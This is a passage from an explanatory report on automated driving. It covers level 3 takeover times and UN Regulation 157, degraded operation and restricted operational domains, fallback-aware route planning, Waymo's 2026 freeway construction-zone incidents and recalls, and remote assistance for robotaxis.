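The slowest takeovers also determine how often cars stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of private cars makes 100,000 handovers a day and the user needs more than ten seconds in 1% of them. If every ADS begins its manoeuvre after ten seconds, 1,000 cars a day will start braking on a motorway with a conscious and willing driver on board. Cutting the average takeover time from four seconds to three would not reduce that number unless some of the slowest 1% also dropped to ten seconds or less.

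Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis pooled 129 studies to find what affects takeover time. On average, people took over faster in more urgent situations and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded faster to warnings by sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, which fits the UN's requirement to combine them. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

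### Phones, drowsiness and sleep

A handheld phone is a problem partly because the person has to put it somewhere and partly because it holds their eyes and attention. Regulation 157 requires the car to suspend non-driving activities on its built-in displays when it issues a transition demand, but the car doesn't control the phone, so someone watching a film on it can keep watching.

This is an argument for letting people use the car's own screen. Banning all non-driving activities would be safer still if everyone obeyed, but a level 3 system would then offer little that a cheaper system does not.

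Drowsiness is harder to handle because it comes on gradually. A drowsy person still blinks and moves their head, only more slowly, so they may pass the availability check. A system that checks only for blinking will accept them, while one that measures how long the eyes stay closed might not. The UN lets manufacturers choose which signs to use and how to combine them, but they must justify the choice with evidence, so two approved cars may differ considerably in how soon they detect drowsiness.

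ISO notes that sleeping is commonly seen as unacceptable at level 3, as is leaving the driver's seat. The warnings could well wake a sleeper within ten seconds, but people are often groggy for minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. A newly woken person can grip the wheel and stare straight ahead, and so pass the attentiveness check, well before they can judge a gap in traffic. If the driver has been asleep, it would probably be better for the ADS to carry out the stop and hand over control only once the car is stationary, though a driver who steers firmly can normally override the system.

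### What a simulator leaves out

Most of these experiments took place in simulators, because testing a five-second warning on a real motorway would be dangerous. People in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower or more careless than on the road. They also know the experiment is about automated driving, so they are probably expecting something to happen, unlike an owner who has used the system every day for a year without an unexpected demand to take over.

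The effect of practice makes this worse. If people respond faster after one takeover, an experiment with six takeovers in an hour mostly measures people with recent practice. In a real car, a driver might have had their last emergency handover eight months ago, or might never have had one.

Small samples cause another problem. Even if none of 26 randomly sampled drivers takes longer than 25.7 seconds, up to about 11% of similar drivers could be slower than that, at the usual 95% confidence level. For safety, the one person in 1,000 who does not respond properly may matter more than the other 999, and researchers can learn nothing about that person from an experiment this small. Simulators are much better for comparing two warnings than for predicting how often either will fail on the road.

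### Known boundaries and sudden failures

A handover works best at an ODD boundary that the ADS can look up in its map. If a car is travelling at 110 km/h and the motorway section ends in 1.5 kilometres, it can issue a takeover demand and wait 45 seconds before it has to brake at 4 m/s² to stop in time. Even the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have taken over with about 20 seconds to spare. A 50-metre map error hardly matters here because it changes the available time by less than two seconds.

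When only the car's own sensors can reveal an obstacle or closed lane, there may be too little time to hand over control. For a top speed of 110 km/h, Regulation 157 requires a forward detection range of at least 110 metres. At that speed the car covers 110 metres in 3.6 seconds, so a person given ten seconds to respond would still be getting ready when the car reached the obstacle. The automated driving system therefore has to brake by itself. Stopping at 5 m/s² takes 93 metres, which leaves the system about half a second to react.

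The United Nations rules require the ADS to stop for a blocked lane without help, so a level 3 system does not rely on the fallback user to swerve past the obstacle at the last moment. The transition demand is useful mainly afterwards, when the car has stopped behind the obstacle and somebody has to decide how to get round it.

Sudden sensor loss lies between these cases. If water has leaked into the lidar housing on a dry, bright day, a human driver is an excellent fallback because the fault does not affect their eyesight. The ADS only has to drive adequately on its other sensors for the few seconds they need to take over. If the lidar has failed because of a cloudburst, the rain also obscures the driver's view through the windscreen. A person who was not watching the road then has to start driving in conditions that the ADS could not handle, even though it had been monitoring the road.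 They may still outperform the ADS, but it would have been better to ask them to take over five minutes earlier, when the forecast changed.

### Making the change easier

The obvious improvement is to warn people earlier. The ADS could announce a likely handover before formally demanding one, so that the person puts down the phone and begins to look around while the ADS is still fully capable. This has almost no downside at a planned exit. For weather and doubtful sensors, an earlier warning rests on weaker evidence and will more often prove unnecessary, the same trade-off as with any other monitor. The notice can use a lower threshold than the demand, because people forgive a few needless notices more easily than a few needless demands to drive.

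Slowing down while waiting also helps. If the car brakes gently at 1 m/s² during the ten seconds, it is down to 74 km/h when the stopping manoeuvre begins, and it comes to rest 308 metres from where it issued the demand instead of 422. The person also takes over a slower car, with more time to deal with whatever is ahead. But on a motorway where everyone else is doing 110 km/h, the car is then 36 km/h slower than the traffic behind it. A moderate reduction makes sense when the forward view is in doubt, but much less sense when the only problem is an exit two kilometres away.

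The car could also hand over only part of the task, continuing to steer and control its speed while the person supervises. Gold, Damböck and colleagues studied this approach in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*. They tested 32 people, plus 16 in a baseline condition, and compared supervising with hands on the wheel with only watching. This approach could suit situations where the car needs human judgement but can still follow its lane.

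Keeping lane-following assistance on after the handover would not work if the car had lost the sensors that find the lane. Regulation 157 also forbids the system from switching automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. The likely danger is that a person who feels the car steering may assume that the ADS is still in charge. The regulation does allow corrective steering that fades out gradually, which gives the driver some help without leaving the car to follow the lane on its own.

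A display can help the driver decide how to respond as well as warn them to take over. Eriksson and colleagues studied how an interface could support safe decisions during a takeover. A display that shows two hands and an instruction to take the wheel could also mark the next lane as occupied. This could keep the driver from steering into that lane, provided the sensors behind the display still work.

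### Taking over while the car is stopping

Under Regulation 157, a person who does not take control within the ten seconds can still do so during the stopping manoeuvre, by the same actions as before. At this point, the vehicle makes the instruction to take over look more urgent, for example by flashing the steering wheel symbol in red.

The chance to take over after the car has started braking is useful, but it comes at an awkward moment. A car travelling at 110 km/h that brakes at 4 m/s² slows to about 67 km/h in three seconds. A person who takes over then has to choose quickly between accelerating back to the speed of the traffic and finishing the stop. Driving on may be fine if a broken sensor triggered the demand to take over, but not if a tyre burst, and the person may not know which happened.

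Lane changes make handing over control more difficult. The ADS normally has to wait at least three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before changing lanes, but it may start earlier if, for example, the shoulder is about to end. Somebody who grabs the wheel halfway across might steer back into the lane they last remember being in, where another car has since closed the gap. The ADS may limit the effect of their steering if it detects an imminent collision, but this protection also depends on the sensors.

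The safest design would probably make it easy to take over in the first few seconds of the stop, then clearly show what the car is doing. "Stopping on the shoulder, no action needed" is a more useful message to a startled person than another red steering wheel icon. But the current rules require the ADS to keep instructing the driver to take over throughout the manoeuvre, even when it can finish a good stop alone and the driver would do better not to intervene.

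### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Carmakers have sold few cars that work this way, and the two German makers that offered them have withdrawn or paused their systems.

| System | Top speed in level 3 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h | Not offered on the facelifted 7 Series |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 95 km/h in Germany | Paused |
| Arcfox Alpha S, level 3 version | 80 km/h | Pilot fleet in Beijing |
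| Deepal SL03, level 3 version | 50 km/h | Pilot fleet in Chongqing |

BMW introduced its system in March 2024 as a €6,000 option. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW said it dropped the system because it offered customers limited benefit and demand was lacking. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported in November that BMW was continuing development.

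Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in the United States in late 2023. In *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Dnistran described its withdrawal this January as temporary. In November, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* still reported that both makers had left level 3 for the time being. Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

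Mercedes and BMW have both turned to systems that require the driver to watch the road the whole time. BMW's works hands-free at normal motorway speeds, up to 130 km/h. It costs €1,450 in the iX3 (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026), about a quarter of the price of the Level 3 system.

The low speed limits made the level 3 handovers much easier. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 to stop at 4 m/s², less than half the total distance needed from 110 km/h. But the limits also confined the system mostly to traffic jams, so drivers had to take back control whenever the jam cleared. S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the reasons these systems disappointed customers. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) is more critical than BMW, describing the handover problem as "managed rather than solved". None of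 these reports attributes the withdrawals to crashes during handovers, so the withdrawals are evidence about what people will pay for more than about safety.

China's industry ministry, by contrast, approved the country's first two level 3 models in December 2025. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that a fleet of one of them, the Arcfox, had driven more than 150,000 kilometres on the road by 16 October. The speed limits in the table come from *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026), a weak source because it is an automated summary of Chinese social media posts. It also reports that designated companies operate both models and that private buyers cannot yet get either.

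More level 3 cars may follow. According to Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026), Guangdong's economic planners urged carmakers in November to seek level 3 approval and road trials. For now, private buyers in Germany, the United States and China appear to have almost no choice of new cars that allow them to read at the wheel.

### Why a robotaxi passenger is different

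None of this applies to robotaxi passengers. A fallback user has agreed to the role, holds a licence, sits at working controls and stays sober and awake. A passenger may be 15 years old, drunk or asleep, and the vehicle may not have a steering wheel. Many people take taxis because they can't drive, so a robotaxi operator that relied on passengers to take over in an emergency would sometimes have no fallback.

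A passenger can reasonably ask the car to stop. They may have noticed something it has not, such as smoke, a sick companion or a coat caught in the door. The car should respond quickly but choose where to stop by the same reasoning as for any other stop. A passenger who presses the stop button in the middle lane of a motorway usually wants to get out safely, so the car should not brake to a halt right there.

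Passengers can also cause fallbacks. Kröger and Brettin include violent interventions by occupants, along with other incorrect behaviour, in their list of reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Their list is for private cars, but the problem is at least as likely in a taxi full of strangers. A robotaxi with a steering wheel must be designed to respond if somebody climbs into the front and grabs it. A firm pull on the wheel is the expected response to a transition demand in a level 3 car, but in a robotaxi it may be a reason to stop.

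## Driving slower, turning round and choosing another route

A robotaxi cannot hand control to its passenger, and if it stops, it may block other road users. Often it can instead continue the trip under tighter limits, which is called degraded operation. Rerouting keeps it off roads where those limits would cause trouble.

### A smaller operational design domain

In 2018 Colwell and colleagues proposed restricting the operational design domain (ODD) while the vehicle is running. Kröger and Brettin summarise the idea as allowing a vehicle with reduced capabilities to keep operating within a restricted version of its ODD. Engineers therefore have to work out beforehand which capabilities each part of the ODD depends on.

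| Lost capability | What the car may no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the forward sensing range | Drive at motorway speed | Drive on slower roads |
| Radar on the left side | Change lanes to the left | Follow its lane or change lanes to the right |
| Precise position on the map | Use roads without visible lane lines | Use well-marked roads |
| An up-to-date map of one district | Enter that district | Drive everywhere else |

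When a monitor detects a loss of capability, the ADS removes the parts of the ODD that depend on it and checks whether the car is still inside what remains. A car that loses half its forward sensing range on a motorway is immediately outside the reduced ODD, so it also needs a planned way to get back inside it, such as slowing down and taking the next exit.

Koopman and colleagues' "micro-ODDs" are small domains with their own rules. According to Kröger and Brettin, they cover infrequent conditions in which the vehicle has more limited capabilities, such as freezing weather, when it drives more slowly. Designers can then make the car allow for ice when it is needed, without slowing it down all year. But the ADS has to determine which domain the car is in, and if it mistakes an icy bridge for a wet one, it will brake too late.

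There are too many combinations of faults to give each one its own domain, just as there are too many to list in a table of fallback rules. Designers will more likely define a handful of restricted domains, so some cars will drive more slowly than their faults require.

### How slow is slow enough

A car can drive safely towards something it has not yet detected only if it can stop within its sensing range. If R is that range, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration, the speed v has to satisfy:

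v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a) ≤ R

Solving for the highest permitted speed gives:

v = √(a² × t² + 2 × a × R) − a × t

With a one-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², a vehicle with a range of 150 metres can stop within that range from speeds of up to 30.9 metres per second, or 111 km/h.

| Sensing range | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 150 m | 111 km/h |
| 100 m | 88 km/h |
| 60 m | 66 km/h |
| 30 m | 43 km/h |
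| 15 m | 28 km/h |

When range falls by 60%, from 150 to 60 metres, the permitted speed falls by only 41%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At very short range, the delay before the brakes take hold matters more. With 15 metres of range, the car travels half that distance during the delay.

R should be the distance at which the sensors reliably detect the hardest obstacle to see that matters, such as a person in dark clothing. Bad weather also tends to worsen the other terms in the formula. If a cloudburst cuts the range to 60 metres, a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking lowers the limit from 66 to 58 km/h. At the same range, the limit is 36 km/h on ice that allows 1 m/s², and 55 km/h on a dry road if a dirty camera needs an extra second to confirm an obstacle.

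The formula assumes that the obstacle is stationary. On a single-track lane, an oncoming car also needs room to stop, so each car can use only half the range. With a range of 60 metres, this lowers the maximum speed from 66 km/h to 43 km/h.

Slowing down does not help with traffic from the side. A car that takes six seconds to cross a road with 80 km/h traffic must be able to detect vehicles 133 metres away. If its sensors reach only 60 metres to the side, it should not cross at all, however carefully it approaches, and should be restricted to routes that avoid such crossings.

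A sudden loss of range also leaves the car going too fast for its new range. Slowing from 111 to 66 km/h takes about 108 metres at 4 m/s², including the one-second delay. The car had already checked 150 metres of road before the loss, so it would have detected anything stationary in that stretch. At a gentler 2 m/s², the same reduction takes about 186 metres, so the car could meet an obstacle just beyond the checked stretch while still going too fast to stop.

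On a motorway where other traffic travels at 110 km/h, a car limited to 66 km/h is itself a hazard, so a car restricted to a low enough speed cannot safely use some roads.

Driving slowly also doesn't help if the car continues into the hazard. On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to the recall filing that followed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The ADS should have stopped instead of continuing in degraded operation.

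### Putting a price on a fallback

The best time to avoid a fallback is often before the car turns into the road. Navigation software treats the road network as a set of junctions joined by segments, gives each segment a cost in minutes, and finds the path with the lowest total. To take the risk of a fallback into account, the software can add it to the cost:

segment cost = driving time + (chance of a fallback × cost of a fallback)

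The segment weights still add up along the route and none is negative, so a standard shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm still works. Adding the segments' chances of a fallback slightly overstates the chance for the whole trip, because a trip that has ended in a fallback cannot have another. For two segments at 1% each, the sum is 2% and the true chance is 1.99%, a negligible difference.

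Suppose a fallback costs the equivalent of 300 minutes of driving, and the car has two possible routes.

| Route | Driving time | Chance of a fallback | Expected cost of a fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 20 min | 2% | 6 min | 26 min |
| Slower | 24 min | 0.2% | 0.6 min | 24.6 min |

The slower route is better by 1.4 minutes. It would be better with any fallback penalty above about 222 minutes, so the operator doesn't need an exact figure. A penalty that high can be reasonable if it includes the passenger's wasted time, a recovery crew, the delay to other traffic and the risk of a crash.

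The penalty for a fallback stop should also vary by road. If it is 60 minutes on a quiet street and 900 in a motorway lane, a 1% chance of a stop adds 0.6 minutes to the street route and 9 to the motorway route. Ordinary navigation software would count only the driving time and probably pick the motorway.

The chance of a fallback is harder to estimate. One input is the age of the map. If changes happen at random, the chance that a segment has changed since the survey is:

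chance of a change = 1 − e^(−age ÷ average time between changes)

If a road segment changes every two years on average, a 30-day-old map of it has about a 4% chance of being wrong. If one change in 20 forces a fallback, the chance that an outdated map causes a fallback on that segment is about 0.2%. If another car in the fleet checked the segment the day before, that chance drops to about 0.007%.

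Even a recent map won't show overnight roadworks, so the operator depends on reports of them. Suppose 70% of the closures a road authority announces happen at the stated time, and the car can handle nine closures out of ten. An announced closure then means a 7% chance of a fallback. If a fallback is counted as 300 minutes of delay, this adds 21 minutes to the route's expected time, which is enough to reroute most city trips. The chance of a fallback should stay above zero even when no closure is reported, because some crews never file a report.

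Bad weather raises the chance of a fallback on many roads at once, so there may be no better route. Waiting can then be the best choice. If the 20-minute trip has a 10% chance of a fallback now and a 1% chance after a shower passes in 15 minutes, the expected total is 50 minutes for leaving now and 38 for leaving later, including the wait.

The expected delay depends heavily on where the car would discover the problem. If a road has a 10% chance of being closed and the car can detect the closure from the last junction before it, the worst outcome might be a six-minute detour, which gives an expected delay of 0.6 minutes. The expected delay rises to 30 minutes if the car can detect the closure only after that junction and the worst outcome is a 300-minute fallback. Freeways have few junctions, so a car that has passed the ramp is committed to its route for longer.

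A route planner that counts only fallbacks misses closures that the ADS fails to recognise, because the vehicle drives straight in without a fallback. Software that estimates the chance of a fallback from the fleet's own records would then rate that road as a good one. The segment cost needs another term for the chance that the ADS enters a dangerous place without recognising the danger. The operator cannot estimate this from the fallback log and has to use reviews of recorded drives or information from remote staff, the police or road crews.

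### Turning round

Sometimes the car detects a blockage only after passing the last junction and has to go back the way it came. Turning round is mainly a response to blocked roads and wrong maps, because a car whose sensors may be unreliable is poorly equipped to do it.

A typical car needs about 11 metres of width to make a U-turn in one movement, but a street with two 3.5-metre lanes is only 7 metres wide. On most streets the car would therefore need to make a three-point turn, which includes reversing across the road. The automated driving system (ADS) has to locate both kerbs, anybody about to step off them, and traffic from both directions, including any cyclist who may be passing between the car and the kerb.

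A U-turn on a wide road might take eight seconds. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in that time, so the ADS needs at least that much sensor range in both directions. A three-point turn might take 25 seconds, in which the same car covers almost 350 metres. Few sensors can reliably check that far along a city street, so the turning car partly depends on other drivers noticing it and slowing down. It should turn where they can see it clearly from a long way off, rather than shortly after a bend or the crest of a hill.

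Reversing straight back avoids blocking the whole road. At 5 km/h, with a half-second delay and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the car can stop in about 1.2 metres, so it only needs to detect stationary objects at short range. The area right behind the bumper is difficult to cover because a small child or a fallen bicycle there may be out of view of a roof-mounted lidar, so the car also needs sensors low down at the back. If the car steers while reversing, its front end swings outwards, so the ADS has to monitor the front corners too.

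When the car reverses out of a street it drove down a minute earlier, it can use the positions of the kerbs and parked cars it stored on the way in and look only for changes. One likely change is that another vehicle has pulled up behind it. The car then cannot reverse until that vehicle does, and a human driver may not expect an empty taxi to back up. Distance is also a limit, since reversing 100 metres at 5 km/h takes 72 seconds, and somebody could turn into the street behind the car in that time.

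After the car turns round, the ADS has to mark the street as blocked, or the shortest route from the car's new position may lead straight back into it. The mark should eventually expire, but how soon depends on the obstruction, since a delivery van may be gone in ten minutes and a trench may stay open for weeks. A short expiry time would handle both if a passing car then checked the street again.

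On a freeway, turning round or reversing would mean driving against fast traffic, so a car that has entered a closed section has to find a way out ahead, stop, or get help.

### Rerouting a whole fleet

When one car finds a closed road, the operator's server can steer the rest of the fleet away by removing that segment from the map or penalising it in route planning. The number of cars that reach the closure before the update depends on how often they come and how long the update takes. If a fleet car reaches a particular ramp every four minutes and the operator takes 20 minutes to confirm and distribute the closure, five more cars will arrive before the update takes effect. Having a person confirm each report prevents false closures but adds to the delay.

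None of this happens if the first car drives in without recognising the closure. The next car runs the same software and will probably make the same mistake, so a fleet can send one car after another into the same roadworks. Human drivers make mistakes too, but they don't all misread a sign in the same way.

The operator can also restrict the fleet before any car detects a problem. According to the same filing, Waymo did this on 20 April, the day of the flood incident. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to rule out driving at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. The restriction applied to 3,791 vehicles as an interim remedy while Waymo worked on a final one. In effect, this applies the restricted ODD to a whole fleet at once. It depends on somebody predicting where the water will be, rather than on each car responding correctly to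 it.

The broadest restriction is to stop using a whole type of road, so that the route planner treats every such road as closed. This is simple and quick, and it works even if nobody yet understands the fault. But avoiding freeways makes trips longer, and the cars meet more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians on ordinary streets. A narrower restriction, such as avoiding freeways only during the hours when road crews usually work, would keep more of the benefit of freeways if the operator could show that the problem was confined to those hours.

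### Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026

Waymo withdrew from freeways twice in 2026. It had tested on California's highways for years and began offering public freeway rides in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By autumn 2026, it drove on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

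The first incidents in Waymo's filing to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), took place in Phoenix. In one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The road authority had planned these closures. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures.

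On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into Bay Area freeway lanes that were under construction. Waymo said the ADS may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post from that week in which a passenger says the car went through cones, swerved round large trucks and sped away from the police, and describes feeling "utterly helpless".

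Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation ADS, the only version then capable of driverless freeway driving. During the restriction, its cars took other roads, which could make rides longer, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had notified the regulators itself.

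The June remedy had several parts:

- The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards.
- A car that detected that it might be in a construction zone would slow down, and it would respond better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones earlier and keep cars out of them.
- Remote assistance could do more to help a car that had entered one anyway.

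According to the amended filing, the first software updates came on 16 June and the first return to freeways on 25 June. Press reports put the return about a month later. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it on 29 July, and Barmann expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days. A gradual return would explain the difference.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November it updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

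These were presumably the three cars that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said had entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* places that incident in the same week. Rivers dates it to the day before the incident on Interstate 280, which would be 5 November, but the dates in the recall fit 9 November better.

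The Interstate 280 incident, by contrast, happened during a traffic break, when police hold back traffic. On 6 November the California Highway Patrol was running one near John Daly Boulevard while there was debris on the road ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars typically weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody can pass. A Waymo reached the front of the queue and looked for a way round. Potter writes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that it edged towards a gap and hesitated until officers drove their cars into the gap. It then rejoined the queue. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder. The Highway Patrol said that it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

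On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applied to Waymo's permits for both commercial deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the earlier restrictions and corrections. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

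When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance. Rides continued on ordinary streets, and Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

Two days later Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerned the closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that fault on 6 November. It had no final remedy for the closed lanes, and Rivers reported on 30 November that keeping the cars off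 freeways was still the only measure.

### Where detection and routing failed

The two main ways to keep a car out of a closed lane are for the operator to route it elsewhere and for the car to recognise the closure and stay out. Both failed in most of these incidents.

| Incident | Routing | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Cars still took ramps to closures that were planned in advance | Cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs |
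| Bay Area, 18 May | Cars still took freeways with active roadworks | Cars did not recognise the zone, or gave other hazards priority |
| Eight incidents, 1 October to 6 November | The June changes did not keep the cars away | The June software did not keep the cars out |
| Interstate 280, 6 November | Hardly possible, because the police were clearing debris | The car tried to pass the police |
| Highway 101, 9 November | The update of 6 November did not keep the cars away | Cars entered lanes marked with cones |

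Phoenix is the clearest example of a routing failure. A fleet operator that knows where and when a closure is planned can block the ramp in its maps before the closure begins. The June filing does not explain why this did not happen, but Waymo has promised to get better at identifying planned construction zones, which suggests that its list of closures was incomplete or did not reach the cars in time.

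In the Bay Area, better detection might not have been enough. If the ADS recognised the cones but gave more weight to avoiding something else, the fault was in how it compared risks. The software also has to treat a row of cones as a single barrier, because cones can stand many metres apart and it will find room to drive between them if it treats each one as a separate obstacle.

An officer's instruction to stop remains in force when a van hides the officer, and a lane remains closed after a lorry knocks over two of its cones. The automated driving system has to store the instruction or closure and obey it until there is good evidence that it has ended.

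Slowing down inside a construction zone is a sensible part of the June remedy. Under the assumptions used above, a car needs about 136 metres to stop from 105 km/h and about 27 metres from 40 km/h. The car slows when it detects that it "may be" in such a zone, so the software can act on weaker evidence than it would need to change its route. But a car that detects no sign of the zone will keep its speed, which is the most dangerous version of the fault.

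Waymo points out that the closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, and it describes the recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety. It also says that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That may well be true of its driving as a whole, but an overall crash rate is weak evidence about the risk to road workers in closed lanes. Eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that this risk is low. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of a collision, 11 in a row without one would still happen about one time in 20.

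The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that a repair has worked. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days up to 9 November. To show with 95% confidence that a new version had cut this rate by 90%, the fleet would have to drive the same freeways as much as before for about 109 days without entering a closed lane. It cannot do that in California while the restriction lasts. Tests with a specialist on board can supply some of the evidence, provided Waymo counts every time the specialist has to keep the car out of a closed lane. Waymo could also run the new software on recordings of the earlier incursions, but this would only show whether the software handles those closures, not whether it would handle unfamiliar ones.

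## After the stop: blocked roads, remote help and moving off again

When a car can neither drive on nor turn back, it stops and waits. It switches on its hazard lights and alerts the company that runs it. Either the ADS or a person at the company then has to work out why it stopped. If the cause was an empty bag in the road, the car can drive on within seconds. A car with a failed lidar may only be able to creep to the kerb, and one with no steering stays where it is until a recovery crew arrives.

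Passengers may be in the car throughout. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) says its support staff contact riders when the car's software detects an interrupted trip. Waymo asks riders to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them get out if they think that is wiser.

### Advice and remote driving

A remote assistant only advises the ADS, often using a mouse and keyboard, for instance to place waypoints for the car to follow. A remote driver typically has a wheel and pedals, and the vehicle may have no ADS.

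If a remote operator's advice arrives late, a stopped car waits a little longer, but a late steering command reaches a car that has moved since the operator sent it.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven American developers that the office questioned in February 2026. All except Tesla said that their remote staff only assist. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo said it had never used remote driving, but according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, some of its American staff can do something close to it by prompting a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane. As of February, they had done so only in training.

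None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell whether a robotaxi typically needs help once an hour or once a month.

### One request, step by step

A traffic light that has lost power makes a good example, because Waymo has described how its cars handle one.

1. The car detects that the signal is dark and treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns.
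2. In most cases the ADS crosses without help. If it is unsure, it sends a request for confirmation and stays where it is.
3. The request waits until a remote assistant is free.
4. The assistant looks at the scene and answers whether it is safe and appropriate to proceed.
5. The ADS compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, then either crosses or rejects the advice.

Waymo's assistants do not watch any car continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). An assistant therefore starts each request knowing nothing about the scene, like a level 3 user who has just looked up from reading. Unlike that user, the assistant can take a few seconds to look around, because the car is standing still.

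### Delay and bad advice

Sending video to the assistant and an answer back to the car takes time. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. At Motional, data took 300 milliseconds to travel from car to assistant and 80 to travel back. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no study or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

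With a round trip of 380 milliseconds, a car doing 50 km/h travels 5.3 metres between a hazard appearing and a remote driver's brake command arriving, even if the driver reacts instantly. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it travels 1.7 metres.

When a car is waiting at a junction, the network delay matters much less than the seconds the remote assistant takes to decide. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers 28 metres in five seconds, so a junction that looked clear to the assistant may not be clear when the answer arrives, and the ADS has to check again before it moves.

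All seven companies assured the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An ADS can easily reject advice to drive into a wall it has detected, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake about something it could not determine with confidence on its own.

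### When the connection drops

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a car that reaches roadworks its ADS cannot handle. The ADS calls a remote operator, who guides the car through and returns control to the ADS at the far end. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer help, so an onboard system has to stop the car.

If the remote operator loses the connection, the ADS cannot be relied on to stop the vehicle safely. It asked for help because the roadworks were outside its ODD, so its designers never established that it could stop safely there. The paper considers several alternatives and finds none adequate. Braking in a straight line risks a rear-end collision. Driver-assistance functions, such as lane keeping, need a human supervisor, and the disconnected operator can no longer supervise them.

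The paper's solution is to give teleoperation (remote assistance or remote driving) its own ODD. This ODD would cover only places where a dedicated system can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without a connection. A company could then treat a lost connection as an interruption to the trip. But it could not use remote operators to send a car anywhere its ADS cannot go, because the stopping system would have to cope with those places too.

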